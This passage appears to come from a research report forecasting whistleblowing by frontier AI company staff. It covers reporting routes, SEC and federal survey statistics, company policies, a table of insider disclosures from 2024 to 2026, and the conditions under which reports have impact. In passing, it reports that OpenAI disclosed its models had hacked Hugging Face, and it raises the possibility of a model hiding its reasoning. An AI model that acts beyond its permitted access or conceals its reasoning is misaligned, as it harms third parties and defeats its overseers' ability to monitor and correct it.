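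The effect of visas on whistleblowing is untested among AI researchers. It is probably in the same direction as in Grittner and Johnson's study, but is unlikely to be the same size for skilled staff with legal status. Hunt and Xie's result on voluntary moves comes from workers much more like AI researchers, and suggests that visa holders will more often delay an external report until they have a new employer or a green card than abandon it.

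## Where employees take their concerns

An employee who decides to report a hazard must also choose whom to tell. That choice affects whether the report reaches someone who can act on it, how easily the company can identify her, and whether anyone outside the company learns that she reported.

### Seven routes

| Route | What the recipient can do | Main risk to the employee | Who would count the report |
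|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the problem or pass it up | The manager knows her name and may have made the decision she objects to | Usually nobody |
| Internal hotline or compliance office | Investigate and question staff | Colleagues may guess who she is even if she gives no name | The company, privately |
| Board of directors | Delay a release or replace an executive | She bypasses the people who set her pay | The company, privately |
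| Regulator | Demand documents, sue or seek a fine | Its questions can show the company what she reported | The regulator, which may publish totals |
| Legislator | Question the company in public and, with a majority, issue subpoenas | Her case may become a political dispute | Nobody |
| Outside evaluator | Test the claim and sometimes publish the result | The evaluator may have to tell the company | Nobody |
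| Journalist | Publish the story | The law protects her least, and the company may search for the source | Nobody |

The Dodd-Frank Act forbids the SEC to disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with some exceptions, according to the annual report on the agency's whistleblower programme (SEC, 2021). A journalist may also promise confidentiality but can't protect a whistleblower from her employer's lawyers if she is identified. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book critical of the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025).

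### Inside first, outside later

The SEC wrote that about 60 per cent of the people who received its whistleblower awards in fiscal 2021 were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75 per cent of those insiders had either raised the concern internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. Campaigners often state this more broadly, saying that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter inside their organisations. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, is one example.

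The original figure therefore covers at least 45 per cent of all recipients, and some of them may have told nobody inside the company. The other recipients included defrauded investors and industry experts, most of whom had no internal channel. Insiders are the right group for a forecast about AI employees, so 75 per cent is still the relevant number.

Results were similar in other years. About 80 per cent of the whistleblowers in the SEC's 2015 report had complained internally or knew that the company was aware of the problem, according to Crowell's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*. The SEC (2019) noted that seven of the eight award recipients in fiscal 2019 had reported internally. The SEC no longer publishes this figure, according to JD Supra.

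Award recipients are unusual because their tips succeeded. The SEC can also pay a higher percentage to people who used an internal system first, and can excuse a late tip from them. Employees who hoped for an award therefore had a financial reason to complain internally. An AI employee reporting a dangerous but lawful release would not have that reason.

The 2010 federal survey supports the SEC's figure without this complication. Of the employees who had gone outside their agency, 76 per cent had also reported inside it, although the survey did not record which they did first. Similarly, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had raised the matter informally and then tried an official channel without success before they approached the press or legislators.

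Beri and Baker found less internal reporting among their 30 famous whistleblowers. Fifteen made their first report inside and 15 outside, while at least 25 made their last report outside, so at least 10 of the 15 who began inside later went outside. Including Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, who were outsiders to the organisations they reported, explains little of the gap, since leaving them out raises the share who began inside only from 50 to 54 per cent. A more likely explanation is that people who report outside first are more likely to become famous.

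All these figures describe people who ended up going outside. A forecaster usually needs the share of internal reporters who later go outside, which the federal data can help estimate. Of the 1,764 employees who told someone able to act, 87 had reported only outside, so 1,677 had reported inside. Of these, 272 (16 per cent) had also gone outside. If AI employees behaved the same way, about five in six of those who reported internally would never report outside.

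Legal protections and rewards can lead employees to report to the government before they report internally. Crowell's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* points out that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who report to the SEC, which gives employees a reason to go there before telling a supervisor. A Justice Department programme begun in 2024 gives an even stronger incentive, because it rewards people only for information that the department does not already have. Companies can usually avoid prosecution by reporting themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint, so an employee who complains internally could lose her reward if her employer reports first. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that employees may go to the department first. However, neither the SEC nor the Justice Department rewards reports about the lawful release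 of a model, and the SEC's awards fell to $60 million in fiscal 2025, far less than in previous years.

### What a busy hotline means

The largest study of internal reporting is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which covers nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, supplied the data but withheld names and the text of the reports.

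Human resources matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9 per cent of the reports. Business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, made up 15.7 per cent, misuse of company assets 11.8 per cent and workplace safety 8.1 per cent. Accounting made up only 0.7 per cent, although Congress had required public companies to set up these systems for accounting complaints.

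At SpeakUp's average rate, a company of Anthropic's size would receive 47 hotline reports a year. By these proportions, about 26 would concern human resources, 7 business integrity and 4 workplace safety. A warning about a model would probably fall under integrity or safety, if it fit any category. Readers could therefore learn little about AI hazards from a published total unless the company broke it down by subject.

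Stubben and Welch also found that companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version of the paper, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of its reporting system was associated with 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9 per cent less paid in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

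Stubben and Welch favour the theory that every company has problems and the number of reports reflects how well managers hear about them. If more reports simply meant more wrongdoing, companies with more hotline reports should have faced more lawsuits, but they did not.

But the study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reporting and avoid breaking the law. The companies that used their reporting systems most were also more profitable, and among large companies, those with weaker governance used them less. Statistical controls can only partly adjust for such differences. The difference in lawsuits is also modest. If one company has 100 pending lawsuits, a similar company whose system use is one standard deviation higher would have about 96.

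The earlier version found no evidence that companies with more internal reports had more external ones. External reports are rare, so the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. The share of internal reports that were about accounting fell after 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act began to reward people for going to the SEC. The rewards may have drawn some accounting complaints away from company hotlines, or other kinds of report may have grown faster.

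If one AI company received 100 hotline reports a year and another of the same size received 10, these results suggest that the second company's employees may be less willing to use the hotline, not that the first company is more dangerous.

### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In August 2025 it was still the only company to have done so among the six that AIWI rated. The other five, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, disclosed only that they had a policy. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic would publish its policy within days, which would make it the second company to do so.

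The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked companies 16 questions about their policies in late 2025. Four Western companies answered, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined. The table gives some of their answers.

| Does the policy cover or allow this? | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the company's own safety framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
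| Credible safety concerns that may break no rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure to suppress safety concerns | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading outsiders about AI capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but no safeguards specified | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with technical safeguards |

The row on concerns about conduct that may break no rule matters most, because California law gives little protection to employees who report a lawful but risky release. An employee could raise such a concern under a written policy at three of the four companies. But a policy is weaker than a law, because she may not be able to enforce it in court if the company dismisses her.

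These are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders could check few of them. Google DeepMind counted its policy as public because anyone can read Google's code of conduct, but AIWI did not accept this as publishing a policy. All four companies said their investigators could examine senior managers without management's approval. Transformer objected that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. OpenAI told the institute that employees could also go to a board member, human resources or an outside third party.

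Policies can also change without the public noticing. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, xAI said its policy covered credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress them and misleading communications. A few months later it listed only violations of law. It also went from having no anonymous reporting to allowing it. Some of these changes may reflect different employees filling in the form rather than a new policy.

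OpenAI and xAI said they set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may take the matter to a regulator. SB 53 has since narrowed this difference by requiring monthly updates.

OpenAI's answers left former employees off the list of people its policy protects from retaliation, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them. The omission could matter because former employees may be the most willing to report.

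A good policy has little effect if employees don't know about it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns on this issue and did not say how many people it interviewed, so its evidence shows that such doubts exist but not how common they are.

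When AIWI rated the six companies, none published how many reports it had received or what became of them. OpenAI had still not committed to doing so in December 2025. Publishing such figures is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### Brussels and the outside evaluators

In November 2025 the EU launched an online tool for securely reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Whistleblower Directive did not cover breaches of the Act until August 2026, so before then people who used the tool had little new protection if their employer found out. Forecasters could compare any yearly totals the Office published with California's only if those totals counted frontier AI employees separately from everyone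 else who used the tool.

Outside evaluators are a newer route for employees' concerns. Altman promised them "employee level" access in September 2026, but the programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

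Apollo Research has disclosed the terms for its team of six assessors, who are inside OpenAI for four months. Under these terms, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to the team. If anyone else approaches the team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved.

According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

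An approved employee could therefore tell Apollo where to look, and Apollo might then find the evidence itself. An employee without approval would risk much more if involving OpenAI meant giving her name, because her chance of identification would rise from the 40 per cent assumed earlier to 100 per cent. With $3 million in unvested shares and a 30 per cent chance of dismissal once identified, her expected loss would rise from $360,000 to $900,000. The chance of dismissal might be lower for someone who used a channel the company had set up, but nobody has tested this.

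An employee who reports to an assessor has unclear legal protection, since SB 53 does not cover such reports. A company can later dispute what an employee was allowed to tell outsiders, as happened with the October dismissals at OpenAI.

### How the choice of route biases a forecast

The whistleblower totals that California's Attorney General will publish from 2027 could stay close to zero even if many employees report, so they may not reflect the number of AI whistleblowers.

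Suppose AI employees make 100 internal reports about hazards in a year. At the federal rate, employees would also take 16 of them outside the company. About a quarter of the outside recipients that federal employees named were law enforcement officials, so about 4 of the 16 might reach the Attorney General. If SB 53 covers a quarter of the employees who made those 4, as in the earlier example of 40 witnesses, the official count would be 1. Even this may be too high, because the 16 per cent includes federal employees who told a union.

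Now suppose that a new law doubles the number of reports, so that the expected official count rises from 1 to 2. Counts this small vary so much by chance that, if reports arrive independently, there is about a 39 per cent chance that the second year's count would be no higher than the first's. A forecaster who looked only at the official count could easily conclude that the law had failed.

The count could also fall because SB 53 succeeded. If the law's anonymous internal process leads managers to fix hazards sooner, fewer employees will need to contact the Attorney General. But the count would also fall if companies used the process to bury complaints. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know what happened to internal reports, and the companies AIWI rated did not publish that information.

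A few people can distort even a large official count. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, two people sent the SEC about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, while everyone else sent about 11,000 each year. The total rose by about 39 per cent because of those two people.

As in other industries, most insiders at frontier AI companies try internal channels before going outside, though the share may differ. Among people who report to regulators, three-quarters is a reasonable starting estimate, because the securities and federal data both show that share. The share may be lower at companies where staff distrust the internal system. Beri and Baker's figure of one-half is unlikely to apply beyond cases that become famous.

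Stubben and Welch warn against treating a high number of internal reports as a sign of wrongdoing, and this probably applies to frontier AI companies too. They linked more internal reports to fewer lawsuits, but that link is untested for AI hazards, which are unlike most of the complaints they studied. It is also unknown how many employees will take concerns to outside evaluators. Under the terms Apollo disclosed, few concerns are likely to come from staff whom OpenAI has not approved.

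## What AI insiders did from 2024 to 2026

Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have spoken out often enough since 2024 to give forecasters a small dataset to compare with rates from other workplaces. The table lists the main public cases from May 2024 to November 2026. In the last column, "fact" means the person revealed specific information outsiders did not have, and "warning" means they gave a general opinion about danger or conduct.

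| Date | Company | People | Current or former staff | Named or anonymous | Route | Fact or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | 1 (Leike) | Former | Named | Social media | Warning |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | 1 (Kokotajlo) | Former | Named | Online forum, then press | Fact |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 13 | 5 current, 8 former | 7 named, 6 anonymous | Open letter | Warning |
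| July 2024 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Anonymous | Regulator | Fact |
| Sept 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | 4 | Former | Named | US Senate | 1 fact, otherwise warnings |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | 1 (Balaji) | Former | Named | Newspaper | Legal claim |
| March 2025–Feb 2026 | OpenAI (6 cases), xAI (5), others (5) | More than 30 in one case, mostly unknown | Both | Anonymous | Press | Facts |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | 1 (Sharma) | Former | Named | Public letter | Warning |
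| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | 1 (Hitzig) | Former | Named | Newspaper essay | Warning |
| July 2026 | Nearly a dozen firms | 1,134 at launch | Current | Named | Open letter | Warning |
| Aug–Sept 2026 | Anthropic | 1 (Benton) | Former | Named | Social media | Warning |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | 1 (Coxon) | Former | Named | Social media | Warning |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | 1 (Hubinger) | Current | Named | Social media | Warning |
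| Oct 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 | Former | Named | New York City Council | Warning |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | 3 | Former (dismissed) | Named | Open letter | Warning |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | 1 (a safety manager) | Former | Named | Press | Warning |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | More than 24 | Unknown | Anonymous | Press | Mostly warnings |

### A letter, a hearing and a copyright claim

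The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024 argued that ordinary whistleblower protection did not cover many of the risks that worried them. Eleven signed as current or former OpenAI staff and two as current or former Google DeepMind staff. The five current employees were Neel Nanda and four anonymous people at OpenAI. They and the eight former employees asked AI companies to:

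- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop withholding vested equity from people who voice it
- create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

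The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. The letter did not describe a particular model or incident.

In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee heard from four insiders: William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Saunders gave the most specific evidence, testifying that for long periods, weak security at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had also signed the Right to Warn letter, so counting events rather than people would include him twice.

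Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped gather the data used to train GPT-4. In October 2024 he told The New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission. OpenAI replied that this was legal as fair use. Balaji alleged illegal conduct to an outsider, so he fits Near and Miceli's definition of a whistleblower. But outsiders already knew that OpenAI trained its models on huge amounts of internet text, so he mainly added first-hand experience and a legal argument. Balaji died in November 2024, and the San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

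### Anonymous disclosures

Since 2025, nearly all the specific facts disclosed by insiders have come from anonymous sources. All 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reached the public through journalists. In April 2025, insiders at OpenAI said the company had cut safety evaluations of its most important models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. In August 2025, the press obtained a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it.

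AIWI's list includes cases that fall outside a strict definition of whistleblowing. For Anthropic, it lists the Pentagon's request that the company drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract. Some engineers objected internally, but the news was more about the government's conduct than Anthropic's.

AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than public disclosure, partly by comparing those 16 cases with six named ones that unfolded over many years, some of them at companies such as Tesla. The table is more direct evidence for this conclusion. Between March 2025 and February 2026 it contains only two named people, Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, and neither revealed a specific hidden fact.

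### The resignations of 2026

Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Two days later Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay, citing concerns about the company's advertising strategy and the possibility that ChatGPT would manipulate its users. Two co-founders of xAI also left that week. Entrepreneur groups their departures with the others but quotes no warning from either, so they are not in the table.

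Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention. He had trained models at OpenAI since 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". On 8 September he announced his resignation on social media and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says he thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but believed no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

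Supporters and critics both called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He is not a whistleblower under this report's definition either, because he criticized the direction of an industry and did not disclose any particular practice.

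Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon left, and later wrote that "we may not survive" the race to build machines smarter than people. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, did not resign, but he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

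On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. Coxon appeared at the request of the council's speaker (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. Former employees can therefore reach lawmakers by invitation, without a formal complaint.

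Three days later, the researchers OpenAI had fired published their letter to its leadership, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest collective action by AI employees began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

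On the first day, 1,134 AI insiders signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories worked at nearly a dozen companies and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also supported the idea. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work on pacing led by the US government, and that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement".

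The letter's mild wording helps explain why so many people signed. It asked governments to prepare a way to slow AI down, and thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support this whether or not they wanted a slowdown now. It also avoided spelling out the worst dangers. An employee whose chief executive had also signed took little risk by signing, so the letter is good evidence of widespread concern but poor evidence that employees would report their employer.

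### The reports of November 2026

The reports in late November that AI employees doubted their companies could safely release new models trace back to an Axios article by Mills. Some of her sources thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. There was also debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

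An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied that employees had such doubts.

### Strict and broad rates

Headcounts are available only for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rate at which insiders speak out can be estimated only for those two companies. The estimate assumes that OpenAI grew steadily from 770 employees at the end of 2023 to 4,000 at the end of 2025 and then stayed the same size. It also assumes that Anthropic grew steadily between its known headcounts of 300 at the end of 2023, 940 at the end of 2024, about 1,960 in September 2025 and 5,300 in September 2026. Under these assumptions, OpenAI had about 8,400 employee-years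 (one person employed for one year) from January 2024 to November 2026, and Anthropic had about 6,200.

A strict definition of whistleblowing counts only disclosures of a specific fact to someone outside the company. OpenAI had nine: Kokotajlo's account of his exit agreement, the complaint that lawyers for employees sent to the SEC about such agreements, Saunders's testimony, and six anonymous cases on AIWI's list. Anthropic had one, the news of the Pentagon's request.

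Under a broad definition that includes everyone who gave any public warning or disclosure, 25 people at OpenAI and 5 at Anthropic qualify. These counts leave out Pacing the Frontier and Mills's sources, who can't be divided between the two companies. They also assume that each anonymous disclosure came from one person who appears nowhere else in the table.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
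| Employee-years | 8,400 | 6,200 | 14,600 |
| Strict: disclosures of facts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Strict rate per 1,000 employee-years | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Broad: people who spoke publicly | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Broad rate per 1,000 employee-years | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The combined strict rate of 0.7 depends on judgments about which cases to count. Leaving out the Pentagon's request would lower it to 0.6. Adding Balaji, the leak about the Astra model's reasoning and the Reuters report on OpenAI's internal dispute over DseWiki would raise it to 0.9.

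The broad rate is far less stable. If Jasmine Wang's guess that 8 to 10 per cent of staff signed Pacing the Frontier holds for OpenAI and Anthropic, 700 to 870 of their employees signed, and counting them would raise the rate from about 2 to between 50 and 60. A forecast of "how many AI employees will speak out" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the forecaster specifies whether a signature counts.

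The strict rate can be compared with the federal survey of 2010, in which about 0.7 in every 1,000 employees saw wrongdoing and told the news media about it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, anonymous insiders made seven disclosures through journalists, or about 0.5 per 1,000 employee-years. The similarity is partly luck, since one article may have several sources and nobody knows how much wrongdoing AI employees saw. But the comparison gives no reason to think that AI employees go to the press much more or much less than federal employees did.

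### Who speaks, and about what

People mostly speak under their own names when they are leaving. Of the nine named people in the table who spoke alone, eight had left or were leaving their company. The exception, Hubinger, was agreeing with someone who had just resigned. Later that month he endorsed an essay by his chief executive on slowing AI development.

The Right to Warn letter shows the same pattern among people who acted together. Four current OpenAI employees signed it, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly 1,400 employed at the time on the growth assumption above. Seven former employees signed, which is at most about 1.4 per cent of former staff, since more than 500 had reportedly signed OpenAI's exit agreements. Former staff may have been up to five times as likely to sign as current staff. They were also more willing to give their names. Among all signatories, six of the eight former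 employees did so, compared with one of the five current employees. If employment made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the evidence on naming is only suggestive.

No current employee of the five best-known frontier companies appears in the table as the named source of a specific hidden fact. Outside those five, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones took his concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. AIWI includes him among its named cases, but anyone could test the image generator, so he had no secret to reveal and Microsoft had no source to look for.

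Collective action involves many more current employees than individual disclosure does, but it reveals less. Only five current employees signed the Right to Warn letter, while more than 1,100 people signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. The combined size of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fourfold between the letters, which explains only a small part of the increase. Pacing the Frontier made no demands of employers and had their support, which probably explains more. Neither letter disclosed a particular hazard. A large group has to agree on a text, and few of its members are likely to know the same secret.

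The evidence for a difference between companies is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's strict rate is about seven times Anthropic's, but AIWI's list ends in February 2026, and more than half of Anthropic's employee-years came after that. In the 12 months AIWI covered, OpenAI had six cases in about 3,400 employee-years and Anthropic had one in about 2,000. If the two companies had the same underlying rate, OpenAI would have at least six of the seven cases about 20 per cent of the time.

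Public warnings from Anthropic insiders also became more common as the company grew. All four of its named speakers came forward in 2026, three of them within a few weeks of each other. AIWI attributes five cases to xAI, but without a headcount we can't calculate a rate. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team also raised concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them.

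### What the table leaves out

Internal reports are almost entirely missing from the public record. The few exceptions, such as Coxon's complaints to his managers, became public only because the employee later left or was dismissed. The federal survey suggests that many reports to outside bodies are missing too. Only about a tenth of the outside recipients that federal employees named were news media. If AI employees chose recipients in the same proportions, the seven anonymous disclosures to journalists would imply about 65 to other outside bodies, nearly all of them confidential. The true number is probably lower, because fewer agencies deal with AI than with government waste.

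Journalists and campaigners also choose which cases become visible. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and selected 22. If many of the others also disclosed specific facts, the strict rate could be several times higher. Journalists have covered OpenAI intensively since it released ChatGPT, and its former employees are well connected and easy for reporters to find. A similar complaint at Meta or Google DeepMind may never have reached the press. AIWI found that all six named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but it chose its cases for their interest, so this finding does not show how common that is among AI employees.

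Some of the anonymous sources may not be employees. Mills describes hers as familiar with the internal debates, which could describe contractors, investors or friends of staff. Two articles may also rely on the same person. Most importantly, the denominator is the whole workforce, not the people who saw something reportable, so a forecaster cannot infer from the rates what share of those people reported it.

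### The four features of the workforce

Almost every fact that came out was known to many people. More than 500 people had signed OpenAI's exit agreements, hundreds of engineers could have exploited the weaknesses Saunders described, several departments at Meta had approved the chatbot document, and more than 30 annotation workers described what they had seen at xAI. No insider in the table published a dangerous-capability result that only a small team knew. The closest exception is the leak about Astra's reasoning, after which OpenAI searched for the source and dismissed three researchers. The earlier reasoning about suspect pools predicts that insiders will mostly disclose widely known facts. A simpler explanation is that such facts have more possible sources, and the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

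As with the Right to Warn letter, either equity or fear for their jobs could explain why so few current employees speak under their own names. Only Kokotajlo's holdings are public in any detail. Coxon's resignation after about four months at Anthropic shows that unvested equity does not stop everyone. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying an Axios report, some of the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to speak publicly. Some of them openly criticise their employers' decisions. Scarce skills may therefore protect a few senior people, while ordinary researchers with similar shares stay quiet.

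Attachment to a mission seems to affect what people say more clearly than whether they speak up. Sharma wrote about values, and Coxon and Benton described a race that endangers everyone but offered no evidence against a particular manager or project. People who think the whole industry is dangerous have little reason to document one company's breach of its own rules, since fixing the breach would not remove that danger. This suggests that mission-driven employees will produce more public warnings than reports a regulator could investigate. These cases do not show whether such employees complain more or less inside their companies.

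The table provides no evidence about visas. Coxon is British and worked in San Francisco, but a forecaster would also need to know his immigration status and that of the colleagues who said nothing. An employee who stayed silent because her visa depended on her job would not appear in the table.

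## What reports change

Most disclosures by AI insiders since 2024 went to the public, not to anyone who could order a company to change. Whether a report to a regulator has any impact depends largely on five conditions.

### Five conditions for impact

For a report to have an effect, the recipient has to understand the claim. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, describe the whistleblower who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC five times over nine years. By his account, nobody would listen until it was far too late. The SEC could have demanded Madoff's records at any point. An official who receives an ambiguous result like the earlier pathogen test would find it even harder to tell whether it matters.

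Outsiders must also be able to check the evidence. According to ProMarket, the violations that get most of the SEC's attention, such as disclosure failures and poor record-keeping, leave paper trails inside companies. A skipped safety test leaves a similar trail, because the company committed to the test in its framework but has no result on file. A tester's suspicion that a model hides its reasoning is harder to check without access to the model.

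If the recipient can compel the company to hand over documents, the employee does not have to take them herself. She can tell the recipient which files to request without keeping copies on her own phone, which lowers her risk of being dismissed for mishandling secrets. Without that power, the recipient depends on the company's goodwill or on whatever documents the employee dares to take.

Usually a rule must also have been broken before a regulator can act. An official who agrees that a lawful release is dangerous may have no authority to intervene.

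Finally, a report has to arrive in time for someone to act on it, and a safety evaluation may last only days. If a tester sees a dangerous result 10 days before a release and an official needs 30 days to obtain and read the files, the company will release the model before the official has read them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

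If each of the five conditions held 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time. In practice, they tend to all hold for fraud and all fail for ambiguous hazards. Managers and journalists can have an effect when fewer of the conditions hold, because a manager can delay a release that breaks no rule and a journalist can embarrass a company without any legal power.

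More tips can prevent harm when an agency can act on them. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

No recipient of reports about AI meets all five conditions in late 2026.

| Condition | California's Attorney General | US Commerce Department's AI centre | European Commission's AI Office | Assessors inside OpenAI |
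|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands test results | Probably only with outside experts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can check the evidence | If it is in documents | If the company cooperates | Yes, and can test models itself | Within the agreed access |
| Can demand documents | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Can act if no rule was broken | Rarely | Only by advising | Rarely | Only by publishing, under agreed terms |
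| Can act before a release | Only through a court, usually too late | Only by persuasion | Possibly, but slowly | Only by persuasion |

The European office comes closest, because the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers since August 2026. However, the office is farther from most frontier AI employees than the other recipients are.

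### Enforcement with and without whistleblowers

The best-known evidence that whistleblowers matter to regulators comes from Call, Martin and colleagues, who examined SEC and Justice Department enforcement actions over misstated company accounts. They identified the actions involving a whistleblower mostly from 934 complaints that employees had filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2010, alleging retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. OSHA has to pass such complaints to the SEC.

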